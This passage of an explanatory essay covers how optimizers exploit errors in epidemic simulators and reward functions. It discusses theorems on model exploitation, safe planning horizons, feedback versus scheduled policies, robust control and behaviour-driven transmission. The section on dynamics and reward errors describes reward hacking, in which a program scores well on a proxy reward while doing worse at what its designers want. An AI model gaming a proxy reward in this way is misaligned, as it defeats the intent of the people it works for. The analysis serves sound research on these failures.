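That slow growth depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A simulator may instead be nearly right about almost every policy and very wrong about a few, perhaps because an unusual sequence of openings and closures triggers a flaw in the code. If one policy in a million has such an error, a ministry that tries 10 policies has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying one of them. A program that tries 10 million at random will almost certainly find at least one. Reinforcement learning may need far fewer attempts, because it concentrates them on whatever has scored well so far.

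Optimization can find a simulator's errors even when the program isn't malicious and the simulator is good. The search has no information about which points come from the simulator's errors, so it counts those points as much as any others.

Some errors don't change how a simulator ranks policies. If its death rate is too low, every policy looks better than it should, but the order may stay the same. Smith and Winkler point out more generally that positively correlated errors reduce the optimizer's curse. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the top-ranked of 100 equally good policies is overrated by about 0.8 standard deviations instead of about 2.5, because only the part of the error that differs between policies can affect which one ranks first.

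Iannucci and colleagues ran their simulator 25 times for each combination of thresholds, which reduces random variation in the results but not errors in the equations, since those are the same in every run. These errors also need not average zero across the available policies. Wearing and colleagues found that the standard assumption about recovery times often makes isolation in particular look more effective than it is, so a search over policies would be biased toward isolation even without the curse.

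Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as noisy evidence and pull it back toward what one expected before running the simulator. If policies of some kind have true values with mean m and standard deviation s, and the simulator's error has standard deviation σ, then with normal distributions the best estimate of a policy's value is

m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (score − m)

In this example, m = 0 and s = 1. A familiar policy scores 2, and the simulator's error for policies like it has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its adjusted value is 1.6. An untried policy scores 3, but the error for policies like it has a standard deviation of 2, so its adjusted value is 0.6. The adjustment therefore reverses the ranking of the two policies.

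Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. This is a serious problem for epidemic policy, because σ is hardest to estimate for policies that nobody has tried. Still, the formula explains why a raw score biases a search toward unfamiliar policies, whose errors tend to be larger in both directions. The search keeps the policies that look better than they are because of these errors and discards those that look worse.

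### Reversed rankings

Overrating the winner is harmless to the choice if it would have won anyway. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by the order of two policies. Their definition concerns transition models. A transition model is the part of a simulator that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. Write J for a policy's expected total reward. The simulator is exploitable, on a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B for which

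J_real(A) > J_real(B) and J_sim(B) > J_sim(A)

The reward function is the same on both sides, so the reversal comes entirely from the simulator's mistakes about what happens next.

Their main theorem implies that such reversals are close to unavoidable. Any two transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, provided that they do not rank all policies in the same order and that both are "non-trivial", meaning that each gives different values to at least some policies.

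The policies in the theorem can choose actions at random, for example by closing schools with probability 0.30 when hospitals are half full. A set of these policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy you can get from it by sufficiently small changes to its probabilities.

Suppose a government can make small adjustments to the strictness of school closures and workplace limits. In reality, tightening school closures by one notch improves the outcome by 1 point, and tightening workplace limits by one notch improves it by 0.2. The simulator gets the effect of school closures exactly right but gives workplace limits no effect. If the government tightens school closures by a tenth of a notch and relaxes workplace limits by a full notch, the simulated score rises by 0.1 but the real outcome worsens by 0.1 (0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1), so the simulator ranks the old and new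 policies in reverse order.

The proof extends this to any number of settings. At each policy, one combination of small adjustments improves the simulated score fastest, and one improves the real outcome fastest. If these directions differ at all, some adjustment raises one value and lowers the other. The directions cannot agree throughout even a small region, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. For functions of this kind, agreement in one region extends everywhere, so the two models would have to rank every policy alike, which the theorem has already ruled out.

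Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the result still holds after excluding every policy that falls short of the best by more than a fixed margin, however small. It also holds for policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation.

This result shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that the reversal is large. In the school example, adjustments a hundred times smaller produce a reversal a hundred times smaller, which would be too small for a minister to notice. The optimizer also won't necessarily choose the worse policy in a reversed pair, because a simulator can swap the policies ranked 400th and 401st and still rank the best one first.

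Many real decisions also fall outside the theorem, because a choice among four scenarios contains no open subset. Even a crude simulator may rank a short list of very different options without any reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple condition that guarantees this for a finite list, and they doubt that one exists. But in one of their examples, the policies keep their order even when 30% of the true transition probabilities are replaced with pure chance.

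The theorem means that a modeler cannot conclude that a very accurate but imperfect simulator ranks all nearby policies correctly. How much harm a ranking mistake could do is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the planning horizon.

### The safe horizon

To leave out trivial reversals, Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if one ranks A above B by more than ε while the other ranks B above A by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that this cannot happen as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

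H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ measures the simulator's error (in the Q-learning formula earlier, it stood for the discount). It is the largest difference, over all states, actions and next-step events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality, given the same state and action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − discount), so a discount of 0.9 per step gives 10 steps. Rewards beyond it still count, but with shrinking weight.

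Let each step be a week of epidemic policy, scored 1 for the best possible week and 0 for the worst. Setting ε = 1 means tolerating reversals worth up to one perfect week. The formula then simplifies to

H = 1 + 1/√δ

The safe horizon is 11 weeks when δ = 0.01 and about 33 weeks when δ = 0.001, so making the simulator ten times as accurate only triples the horizon. A plan for a full year would require δ below 0.0004.

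Bhamidipaty and colleagues use an example to prove that the limit cannot be improved, and the same example shows where the limit comes from. In epidemic terms, each week under control earns 1 point, and each week after control is lost earns 0. A government can use either of two measures, one that is safe and one that carries a 1% risk each week of losing control permanently. The simulator swaps the two, so its probabilities are off by at most 0.01.

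Over an effective horizon of 11 weeks, the safe measure is worth 11 points and the risky one 10. A government that follows the simulator chooses the risky one and loses one point, the value of one perfect week, which is exactly the tolerance. Over an effective horizon of 100 weeks, the same 1% mistake reduces the value from 100 points to about 50.

While errors are small, the largest possible reversal grows with roughly the square of the horizon, because a longer plan contains more weeks in which something can go wrong and each failure spoils more of the weeks that follow. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a simpler rule that follows from the formula: reversals larger than ε are impossible if the horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ).

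Nobody knows δ for a real epidemic, and it is a very strict measure. If a simulator gives a 30% chance that intensive-care occupancy will pass 5,000 beds next week, δ = 0.01 requires the real chance to be between 29% and 31%. The same margin must hold for every other event, under every possible action, in every state the epidemic could reach, including states no country has ever been in. One badly modeled situation can raise δ, even if no sensible policy would lead to it.

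The measure also treats a near miss as a complete miss. If a simulator predicts with certainty that there will be 4,000 patients next week, and there will certainly be 4,001, its δ is 1. The formula then allows a horizon of two weeks, which is far too cautious for an error of one patient. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a simulator with the maximum error of 1 can still give exactly correct values for every policy. A policy may still be fine beyond the safe horizon, even though the guarantee no longer covers it.

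They also prove the opposite case. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two actions if they are nearly tied. What matters is how the error compares with the advantage at stake, and a short inequality expresses this:

real advantage of A over B ≥ simulated advantage − error for A − error for B

Report 9's comparison of intensive-care demand with and without suppression does well on this test because the simulated gap was so wide, but the contiguous cull does poorly.

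Zhu and colleagues turn the inequality into a rule for AI agents that plan with a world model, a simulator learned from data. The agent adopts a proposed change only if the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the relevant error, and otherwise gathers more evidence. They tested the rule on tasks where a small language model must call software tools correctly. On one benchmark, always following the world model cut the success rate from 69% to 22.5%, while the rule raised it to 78%. On two others, always following the world model helped slightly and the rule helped much more.

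### Why accuracy on average is the wrong guarantee

Modelers usually check a simulator by measuring its average error on data they did not use to build it. This is a reasonable test of a forecast, but a policy chosen with the simulator can change which situations come up.

Suppose a simulator is right in every situation except one, which made up 1% of the historical record. Checked against that record, it is 99% accurate. A search then finds that the simulator gives high rewards in that one situation, and selects a policy that spends half its time there. Under the new policy, the simulator is wrong half the time, even though it hasn't changed. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes this danger and proposes training simulators against a policy chosen to expose their errors.

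In this example the average error grew fiftyfold because the situation became fifty times as common. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no situation becomes more than k times as common under the new policy, the average squared error grows by at most a factor of k. If the policy reaches situations that never appeared in the data, even a simulator with zero error on the data can be wrong by any amount.

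Epidemic records cover only the measures that governments took, at the times they took them. In most countries, governments imposed strict measures when hospitals were filling up, so the data contain little evidence about strict measures at low case numbers or about reopening in the middle of a peak. An optimizer's search isn't limited to the situations in the records. A policy can also make old data misleading by changing how people behave, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

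You et al. also show that if no candidate plan's simulated value is off by more than g, the plan the optimizer picks is at most 2g worse than the best available. For example, let g = 1, and suppose the best plan is worth 10 and another is worth 8, but both score 9 in the simulator. The optimizer may pick the second and lose 2. This guarantee depends on the largest error among all the plans under consideration, which cannot be determined from an average error over past data.

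The most dangerous errors make a bad plan look good, because the optimizer searches for high scores. You et al. call such a plan a "hole". Errors that make the best plan look worse than it is also matter, as in the example above. The inequality in You et al. includes a second term for them, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it says that only the first kind matters. But underrating the best plan does limited harm if other good plans remain, whereas the optimizer may choose a single greatly overrated plan however many good ones there are.

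Next, You and colleagues tested whether prediction error is related to success. They trained world models for simulated control tasks and had a planner use them to choose actions. On a task that required pushing an object into place, three models trained in the same way had similar prediction errors, the highest about 16% above the lowest, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024, practically zero. When they measured accuracy on the states that the planner's candidate actions reached, the correlation with success was 0.62. They had only three training runs per setup, so these numbers are rough, but the contrast is large.

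Even without a shift to new situations, a simulator's average error can hide the errors that affect the agent's task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six numbers describe things relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe irrelevant things, such as a color and some drifting objects. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions of the irrelevant numbers, the agent succeeded 97% of the time, the same as with a perfect simulator. When they put almost all the noise on the relevant numbers, with the total error within 1% of the first case, the success rate fell to 37%.

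Across 55 simulators, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with error on the relevant quantities, but only −0.25 with total error. Measuring error on the relevant quantities would be a good way to check simulators if modelers knew in advance which quantities those were. Wang and colleagues knew because they had designed the world, and when they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, the method failed. Relevance also changed with the task. Errors about color were harmless until the researchers made color determine which of two goals was correct.

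An epidemic simulator that gets the total number of patients about right but their ages wrong may be adequate for deciding how many tests to order, but it would be a poor guide to whom to vaccinate first.

Rare events add another difficulty. The simulators that Wang and colleagues trained from data were systematically biased about uncommon events that barely affected the average error but decided whether the plan worked. Epidemics have similar events, such as the arrival of a new variant or a hospital running out of staff. A simulator can miss all of them and still match the case counts for most weeks of the year.

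Observing the chosen policy in use may not reveal the problem either. If the policy does poorly, the cause may be an error in the simulator or poor planning with a sound one. Zhu and colleagues prove that repeating the same policy, however many times, can't always distinguish these causes, because the answer can depend on what would have happened after actions that nobody took. Trying some of those actions can settle the question. An AI developer can often do this easily, but a government in the middle of an epidemic usually can't.

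### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the reward

So far the objective has been right and the simulator wrong, but the objective can also be wrong. In reward hacking, a program scores well on a reward function that is only a proxy for what its designers want, while doing worse at what they want. For example, a government that rewarded hospitals for low recorded infections might lead them to test less.

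The definition of model exploitation is deliberately patterned on the one Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. In their definition, the environment is the same but the reward functions differ, so that the true reward ranks policy A above policy B and the substitute ranks B above A. They also proved that such reversals are nearly unavoidable on large policy sets. Their proof does not cover errors in the dynamics, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues constructed a more general one that covers errors in either the reward or the dynamics.

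They also show that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose A is better in reality but the simulator ranks B higher. The rewritten case keeps the real dynamics but changes the reward function. The new reward for each combination of state and action is how often B leads to it in the real world minus how often A does. B scores higher than A under this reward because it reaches the positively rewarded combinations more often and the negatively rewarded ones less often. An optimizer that knew the real dynamics perfectly but used this reward would therefore wrongly prefer B, just as the optimizer with the faulty simulator does.

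The trick has little practical use, since one has to know A and B, and how both behave in reality, before constructing the reward. It also guarantees the same verdict only for that pair. Still, it shows that the two failures have the same form, and some omissions fit either description. If Donaldson is right that the contiguous cull drew vets away from more urgent work, the omission can be described as a simulator error, because simulated culling delayed nothing else, or as an error in the objective, because it gave no weight to vets' time.

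The rewriting does not always work in the other direction, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues show with a counterexample. A simple case shows why. Suppose the true objective is to minimize days of lockdown, and the candidates are schedules fixed in advance. Any epidemic simulator will rank the schedules correctly, however wrong it is about the virus, because each schedule specifies its number of lockdown days. A mistaken reward function that gives points for lockdown days would reverse the ranking, which no error in the dynamics can do.

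Better measurements of transmission can, in principle, correct a simulator's dynamics, but they cannot determine how many days of school closure are worth one intensive-care bed. If that number is wrong, an optimizer would choose the wrong policy even in a perfect simulator.

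## Why the best policy on paper fails when its timing or parameters are wrong

A government can do badly by acting on the wrong day, even if its equations and parameters are correct and everyone accepts its objective. Morris and colleagues proved which plan is optimal in the SIR model, then moved its start a week earlier or later.

### Holding infections level, then stopping them

The task is to make the epidemic's peak as low as possible with one intervention of limited length, such as 28 days. During the intervention, the government can set transmission anywhere between zero and its normal level, and can change it at any time. Transmission is at its normal level before and after the intervention.

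The size of any later wave depends on how many people are infectious (I) and how many are susceptible (S) when the measures end. The SIR equations give its peak as

I + S − 1/R0 − (1/R0) × ln(R0 × S)

provided R0 × S is above 1. A government can shrink the later wave by reducing either number. To reduce I, it stops transmission, and infectious people recover without infecting anyone. Reducing S without a vaccine means letting people catch the disease. The limit is that I must not rise above its level on the first day of the measures, because that would set a new and higher peak. Under that limit, the fastest way to use up susceptible people is to keep I exactly where it is, which means holding Re at 1.

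The best plan does both, in a fixed order. With R0 = 3 and a 14-day infectious period, it holds Re at 1 for about 17 days and then stops transmission completely for 11. If the government reversed the order, the 11 days without transmission would cut I by more than half, and holding it at that lower level for 17 days would immunize less than half as many people. The reversed plan would gain nothing in return, because both orders end with the same number of infectious people.

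The plan also needs a start date. An earlier start lowers the first peak but leaves more susceptible people for the second wave, and a later start does the opposite. The best date makes the two peaks equal. In an epidemic that begins with one infectious person in ten thousand, that date is day 53, when nearly 14% of the population is infectious. Infections then peak twice at 14%, instead of once at 30%. Morris and colleagues therefore conclude that the government started too late if no second wave follows such an intervention.

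No government could adjust transmission this finely, but simpler plans work nearly as well. Holding transmission at one well-chosen level for all 28 days gives almost the same peak. Stopping it completely for 28 days gives a peak of 16%, and complete suppression is the best plan when the intervention is short enough.

### A week early or a week late

On day 53, infections are growing by about 10% a day. Solving the equations with the same settings gives these peaks, as percentages of the population infectious at once:

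| Plan | A week early | On time | A week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, then suppress, for 28 days | 21 | 14 | 24 |
| Suppress completely for 28 days | 23 | 16 | 26 |
| Hold, then suppress, plus a permanent 25% cut in transmission | 13 | 10 | 14 |

With no measures, the peak is 30%, so a week's delay removes about 60% of the optimal plan's benefit. Morris and colleagues describe the late peak as barely reduced, which is a little strong for the optimal plan but fair for complete suppression.

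The damage is this large because the optimal plan starts when infections are rising fast. Holding infections level uses up susceptible people only if many people are infectious. Suppression works by letting infectious people recover, so it also depends on there being many of them. The plan therefore waits until late in the rise before the peak. Waiting makes the plan effective in the simulator, but it also means that a one-week timing error changes the number of infectious people far more than it would near the beginning of the epidemic, which leaves no margin for error.

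A one-week timing error is small compared with the delay that hospital data can introduce. If hospital figures lag infections by 14 days, they first show 14% of the population infectious on day 67. A government that waited for that signal would intervene only three days before an uncontrolled epidemic would peak.

Starting late is worse than starting early because the peak has already happened by the time the measures begin to work. An early start produces a large second wave, but that wave is slower because some people became immune during the intervention. It peaks about two months after the measures start and a month after they end. In the meantime, a government can add hospital beds, learn more about the disease, or intervene again.

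Morris and colleagues recommend adding weak measures that last the whole epidemic, as shown in the last row of the table. In their example, these measures cut transmission by 25%, and the table assumes that the government recalculates the 28-day plan for the slower epidemic. The weak measures lower the peak by about 4 percentage points if the plan starts on time, and by about 10 if it starts a week late. They make timing errors less harmful because infections change more slowly around the start date. Even without any 28-day plan, they hold the peak to about 20%, which is lower than the peak under a perfect plan alone if it starts a week early or late.

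These results come from the simplest epidemic model. Morris and colleagues chose it, arguing that the danger comes from exponential growth and would not disappear in a more realistic model. That seems right, though the exact percentages would change. The results also depend on the fixed 28-day duration, which represents the social and economic costs of restrictions. A government that can extend its lockdown when things go badly has more room for error.

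The objective of minimizing the peak is also questionable. Based on van Heusden and colleagues' figure for hospital occupancy, a peak of 14% infectious would put about 1% of the population in hospital at once, more than most health services could treat. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that when the peak will exceed capacity anyway, the plan with the lowest peak may not overload hospitals the least.

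*Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the combined cost of infections and restrictions over several years, instead of limiting the number of days of restrictions. It finds that even short delays raise the total cost substantially if the disease is severe. With a constant R0, the best response is usually either a large reduction in transmission or none. For a disease with an R0 of 2, the optimal reduction jumps from zero to about half when severity passes a critical value.

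At the critical value where the policy jumps, the two responses perform equally well, so slightly misjudging severity there does little harm. The harm is much greater when the misjudgment puts the policy well on the wrong side of that value. Which side a disease falls on is partly a value judgment, since "severity" in this model includes the weight given to infections relative to restrictions.

### Schedules and feedback when the parameters are wrong

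Morris and colleagues assumed that the government knows R0 and the infectious period exactly. *Integrating macroeconomic and public health impacts in social planning policies* (Cornfeld, Niu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its model combines an epidemic with a simple economy like that of the United States. Officials choose how far to reduce employment, which lowers both output and transmission, until a vaccine becomes widely available after about 18 months. The objective adds lost output to lost lives, valued at $3.81 million per death.

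The comparison covers three policies: a fixed cut in employment, an optimized open-loop schedule that tightens and loosens the cuts over time, and a feedback policy that adjusts employment to keep Re near a target.

When officials know the parameters, the optimized schedule beats the best fixed policy, and feedback performs almost as well as the schedule. The schedule loses this advantage when officials misjudge how contagious the disease is. If they underestimate transmission, too many people die, and if they overestimate it, the economy shrinks for little benefit. The schedule does similarly badly when they misjudge how much a cut in employment reduces transmission. Feedback performs nearly as well under either error as it does when the parameters are known.

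A small error in estimating how contagious a disease is can make a schedule fail. If the infectious period is four days and we ignore immunity, a schedule meant to hold Re at 0.97 roughly halves infections over 100 days. If the disease is 10% more contagious than officials assumed, the same schedule holds Re at about 1.07, and infections grow more than fivefold. The schedule does not adjust to that growth. An 18-month plan also extends far beyond the period a simulator can safely be used to plan for, unless its errors are tiny.

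Adjusting policy in response to Re works because the best target for Re hardly depends on the parameters that officials get wrong. Cornfeld and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for values of R0 from about 2.6 to 3.2. Across that range, the best employment cuts in the strictest phase differed by about 400%, while the best values of Re differed by about 6% and were all slightly below 1.

The model assumes that people become more careful on their own within about a month. With the economy fully open, that lowers the reproduction number to about 1.2 for the least contagious version of the disease and 1.8 for the most contagious. Both governments aim for a number close to 1, because infections grow exponentially above 1, and well below it the output lost to further restrictions outweighs their benefit. Employment cuts therefore have to remove an excess of about 0.2 in the first case and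 0.8 in the second, so the second government needs about four times the reduction, which explains the contrast.

The 400% and 6% figures come from the study's preprint. The version published in the journal *Epidemics* reaches the same conclusions about the three policies and also reports that temporary limits on economic activity reduce both deaths and total economic loss, so health and the economy are not always in competition. Li, Shivam and colleagues (2021) also found, in an earlier model, that feedback was more robust to uncertainty than optimal control, but two researchers worked on both studies, so the findings are not fully independent.

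### How a feedback rule corrects itself

Van Heusden and colleagues show the workings of feedback more plainly, with a rule that any control engineer would recognize. Let e be the gap between the target and the latest measurement. The rule sets the change in permitted social activity to

K_p × e + K_i × (the sum of all past gaps)

where K_p and K_i are constants that determine how strongly the rule reacts. The first term responds to the present. The second keeps growing for as long as infections stay above the target, so it goes on tightening restrictions until the gap closes.

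The second term matters when something unmeasured changes. In one simulation, public compliance dropped on day 50. The full rule brought infections back to the target. Under a rule with only the first term, infections settled at a higher level, because that rule tightens restrictions only while the gap is growing. When officials had only a few levels of restriction to choose from, the first-term-only rule led to 85% more infections. Van Heusden and colleagues suggest that most governments in effect used this weaker rule during COVID-19, reacting only to current numbers.

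They also measure the gap on a logarithmic scale. Since ln(p × I) = ln p + ln I, a constant reporting fraction p shifts the curve without changing its slope, so the rule can react correctly to growth without an estimate of p.

Across 400 simulated epidemics with very different parameters, 40% exceeded 13,500 simultaneous infections after restrictions loosened under a preset policy. With the feedback rule, every epidemic stayed below 550. The restrictions needed to achieve this varied widely from one epidemic to another, so a government using such a rule can predict its hospital load fairly well but cannot tell businesses in advance when they will be open.

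### Late data and wrong targets

These results, which make feedback look almost immune to the simulator's errors, come from tests in other simulators. Cornfeld and colleagues tested their policy in a model with the same equations as the one that produced it but different parameters, so we learn little from their tests about structural misspecification. Van Heusden and colleagues' test is harder, because their rule came from a cruder model, but both studies still assume that strict enough measures will stop the spread.

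Measurement is a bigger practical worry. The feedback policy in Cornfeld and colleagues' model uses the true value of Re, without delay or error, but real officials have to estimate Re from reported cases. Van Heusden and colleagues include a delay, and find that cutting it from 14 days to 2 reduces total infections in a simulated outbreak by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions overall. Changing the rules every two weeks works about as well as changing them daily, but waiting four weeks between changes makes infections swing up and down.

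In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, Beregi, Parag and colleagues (2025) tested how bad the data can get before it stops being worthwhile to adjust policy in response. At each weekly or fortnightly review, their program simulates roughly the next two weeks under each of three options (no restrictions, social distancing and lockdown) and picks the one with the best expected result. They compared this with a policy that uses no data and alternates 45 days of lockdown with 9 days of normal life.

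For a disease like COVID-19, the fixed cycle can do better once cases take an average of 10.5 to 14 days or more to appear in the data. Delays of 9 to 12 days are realistic, and Italy had similar ones during the pandemic. With a 10.5-day delay and fewer than a third of infections reported, infections overshot the target about fivefold under weekly reviews and tenfold under fortnightly ones.

The speed of the disease explains much of this. In an uncontrolled epidemic with the study's COVID-19 parameters, infections multiply about twelvefold in 10.5 days. With its Ebola parameters, they only double in that time, and the overshoot is three- to fourfold. A delay that varies from case to case does less harm than a constant one with the same average, because some reports arrive early enough to be useful.

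The fixed cycle still isn't a good general choice. It costs more than feedback, and Beregi and colleagues had to tune it to a known R0. If the disease is more contagious than expected, the cycle may fail to contain it, whereas their feedback program kept control when R0 rose from 3.5 to 4.5 partway through an epidemic. They also deliberately gave the program raw case counts to find the limits of uncorrected data. A real health agency could do somewhat better by estimating the missing recent cases. Even so, the comparison shows that a government's choice between a schedule and feedback should depend on whether it knows the disease or its current spread better.

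Feedback helps a government reach its target, but it also leaves errors in the target uncorrected, because the target comes from the simulator and the objective. Cornfeld and colleagues' policy aims for an Re just below 1 partly because their model assumes a vaccine will arrive within 18 months and puts a particular price on each death. If the vaccine never arrives, a controller could hold Re exactly at that value for years and still be following the wrong policy.

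### Planning for the worst plausible case

A government can also prepare for wrong parameters before it sees any data, by choosing a policy that would be tolerable under several possible values. She, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Control of SIR Epidemics*, start with an optimal policy that leaves no room for error. Officials want to isolate as few people as possible while keeping infections below a cap of 1% of the population. With perfect information, they should do nothing until infections reach the cap and then isolate infectious people at a daily rate of

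β × S − γ

which is just enough to stop further growth.

If they underestimate β by a tenth in She and colleagues' example, where the true β is 0.16, infections pass the cap and keep growing by about 1.6% a day, doubling in six or seven weeks. The policy uses up-to-date measurements of S, but its formula has no term for how far infections have risen above the cap, so the breach does not lead to stricter isolation.

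She et al. solve this by using the highest plausible β, the lowest plausible γ and the most pessimistic reading of the noisy data in the same formula. This kept infections under the cap in their simulation, but isolation started earlier, was stricter and lasted longer than the true parameters required. This excess grows as the range of plausible values widens.

Pessimism is harder to apply when restrictions might also turn out worse than expected. On 9 March 2020, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, said he was very resistant to measures that might not help but would take away people's livelihoods. He was concerned about uncertainty in the policy, while She and colleagues considered only uncertainty about the disease. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, 2023) uses robust control to put both into one model.

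In one model, a planner faces 16 possible versions of an epidemic, which combine two values each for R0 (1.5 or 4.5), the death rate among those infected (0.5% or 2%), the effectiveness of quarantine, and the damage quarantine does to productivity. If the planner knew which version was true, the best policy could be anything from no quarantine to isolating 80% of the population. The planner doesn't know, and starts by giving each version equal weight.

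An ordinary planner minimizes the average cost. A robust planner imagines an opponent who shifts the weights toward whichever versions make the chosen policy look worst. The opponent pays a penalty for moving far from the original weights, which stops the planner from preparing for absurdly unlikely disasters. The new weight on each version is proportional to

original weight × exp(cost under that version / ξ)

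where a smaller ξ means a more cautious planner.

Suppose there are two versions, mild and severe, with equal weights. A light policy has a loss of 1 if the disease is mild and 5 if it is severe, and a strict policy has a loss of 3.5 either way. The ordinary planner picks the light policy, whose average loss is 3. With ξ = 2, the opponent puts 88% of the weight on the severe version. The light policy's loss is then about 3.9 after subtracting the penalty, which is more than 3.5, so the robust planner picks the strict policy.

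In the full model, uncertainty about the disease and the effectiveness of quarantine leads to stricter measures, as She and colleagues' approach would suggest. Uncertainty about economic damage leads to looser ones, which partly supports de Blasio's reasoning, but this effect is smaller. The ordinary planner begins with no quarantine, isolates about half the population around week 8 and stops by week 15. The robust planner isolates 25% immediately, goes above 60% and continues for almost 25 weeks. When Barnett and colleagues simulated both policies with each parameter set to the average of its possible values, infections reached about 15% of the population under the ordinary policy but stayed below 10% under the robust one. Deaths were about 1.5% of the population under the ordinary policy and 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points lower under the robust one.

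The strict side wins because deaths are permanent, while in this model productivity recovers after quarantine ends. Much of the argument depends on that assumption. If long closures leave children with lasting gaps in their education, or businesses never reopen, some of the harm from quarantine is permanent too, and the balance could shift. The planner also never learns which of the 16 versions is true during the epidemic. A real government would learn something from the first weeks of data, and might then want to relax quarantine sooner than this planner does.

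## People who change their behavior in response to the disease and the policy

When hospitals fill up, many people cancel trips and avoid restaurants before any official tells them to, and when the news improves they go out again. The basic SIR model cannot represent this, because its transmission rate β stays constant unless the modeler changes it. In *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models*, Perra, Balcan and colleagues (2011) warned that models of this kind can work very well for mild epidemics but are of limited use once knowledge of a disease changes how people live.

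### Transmission that falls as deaths rise

The simplest repair makes β fall when deaths rise:

β(t) = β0 / [1 + (deaths per day / c)^k]

Here β0 is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, c is the number of daily deaths at which caution halves transmission, and k controls how sharply people react around that number. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, studied how this change affects an epidemic. Even without government action, more deaths make people more careful, which slows infections and later lowers deaths, and then people relax again.

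In the SIR model with R0 = 3, infections stop growing only when two thirds of the population is immune. With the new rule, caution can bring Re down to 1 while almost everyone is still susceptible. Setting Re to 1 and S close to 1 gives the death rate at which this happens:

deaths per day ≈ c × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, the population is 10 million, R0 is 3, c is 50 deaths a day and k is 2, so deaths level off near 71 a day. People are careful enough above that level to make infections shrink, and they relax enough below it to let infections grow, so the epidemic settles into a long plateau instead of a peak. If 1% of infections are fatal, 71 deaths a day means 7,100 infections a day, and after 100 days on the plateau only 7% of the population has caught the disease. Most people can still be infected, so the danger hasn't passed just because growth has stopped.

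The height of the plateau depends more on the public's tolerance for deaths than on the virus. Doubling c doubles the plateau, while doubling R0 from 3 to 6 raises it only from 71 to 112 deaths a day. The fatality rate doesn't appear in the formula.

Repeated waves come from the delay between infection and death. Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay, averaging between 7 and 28 days, before each death, so people in this version of the model react to deaths that reflect infections from weeks earlier. While deaths are still low, people carry on as normal and infections climb far past the plateau. Deaths then rise, and people stay cautious long enough to push infections well below the plateau. When deaths fall, people relax and infections can climb again. Longer delays make bigger waves, just as late hospital data made infections overshoot under the feedback policies governments might choose.

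The data only partly fit the simple rule. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's records of people's movements in 17 US states. In most of them, people began to move around more before deaths had peaked, when the model predicts they should still have been cutting back. The researchers then added fatigue, which reduces caution as deaths accumulate, and lasting habits such as mask wearing, which make each contact safer. The extended model can reproduce the pattern, but they added those terms after seeing it, and they present the result as a proof of concept. The general idea that caution shapes epidemics has better support than any particular formula for it.

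Leaving caution out also distorts what a modeler infers from past data. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with constant β and three models in which deaths make people more cautious to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. Each behavioral model fitted better than the constant-β model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In all 20, the constant-β model gave a lower R0 than the behavioral model they examined most closely, by a median of 1.26. But it predicted more total infections, by a median of about 3% of the population.

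These two errors have the same source, although they look contradictory. Deaths in most of these places rose fast and fell slowly. A single value of β has to cover both phases, so the fitted value is a compromise that is too low for the beginning, when people were behaving normally. Only immunity can end the epidemic in this model, so more people have to be infected before it ends. Pant and colleagues also simulated death counts with a behavioral model whose R0 they knew, and fitting the constant-β model to those counts produced both errors again.

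They call this double bias mathematically inevitable, but their proof doesn't go that far. It shows that caution cannot increase total infections if both models have the same R0, but the R0 values differed in the fits to real data. They also point out that an extra parameter is likely to produce a closer fit in any case. New York is an exception, since its residents changed their behavior a great deal and yet the constant-β model fitted its deaths better.

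### Caution before the order

Suppose an epidemic starts with a reproduction number of 3. As frightening news spreads, people's own caution lowers it to 1.4. The government then orders a lockdown, and it drops to 0.8. If a modeler fits these events with a simulator in which transmission can change only on the day of the lockdown, the fit attributes the whole fall from 3 to 0.8, a 73% cut in transmission, to the lockdown. The lockdown actually reduced transmission by 43%, from 1.4 to 0.8.

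The modeler now runs the simulator without a lockdown to see what the order achieved. The reproduction number stays at 3, and the simulated epidemic is catastrophic. In reality the reproduction number would have been 1.4, and lower still if rising deaths had frightened more people. The simulator's predictions are nearly right for the policy the government chose but badly wrong for the alternative, because the modeler fitted it to the chosen policy. A program that searched this simulator for the best policy would therefore overrate lockdowns compared with milder measures.

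The same mistake can make a government too confident in a lockdown. A year later, a public that is no longer afraid might behave normally until the government orders another one. Officials who rely on the 73% figure would expect the reproduction number to drop from 3 to 0.8 again. With a true effect of 43%, it would drop only to 1.7, and infections would keep growing.

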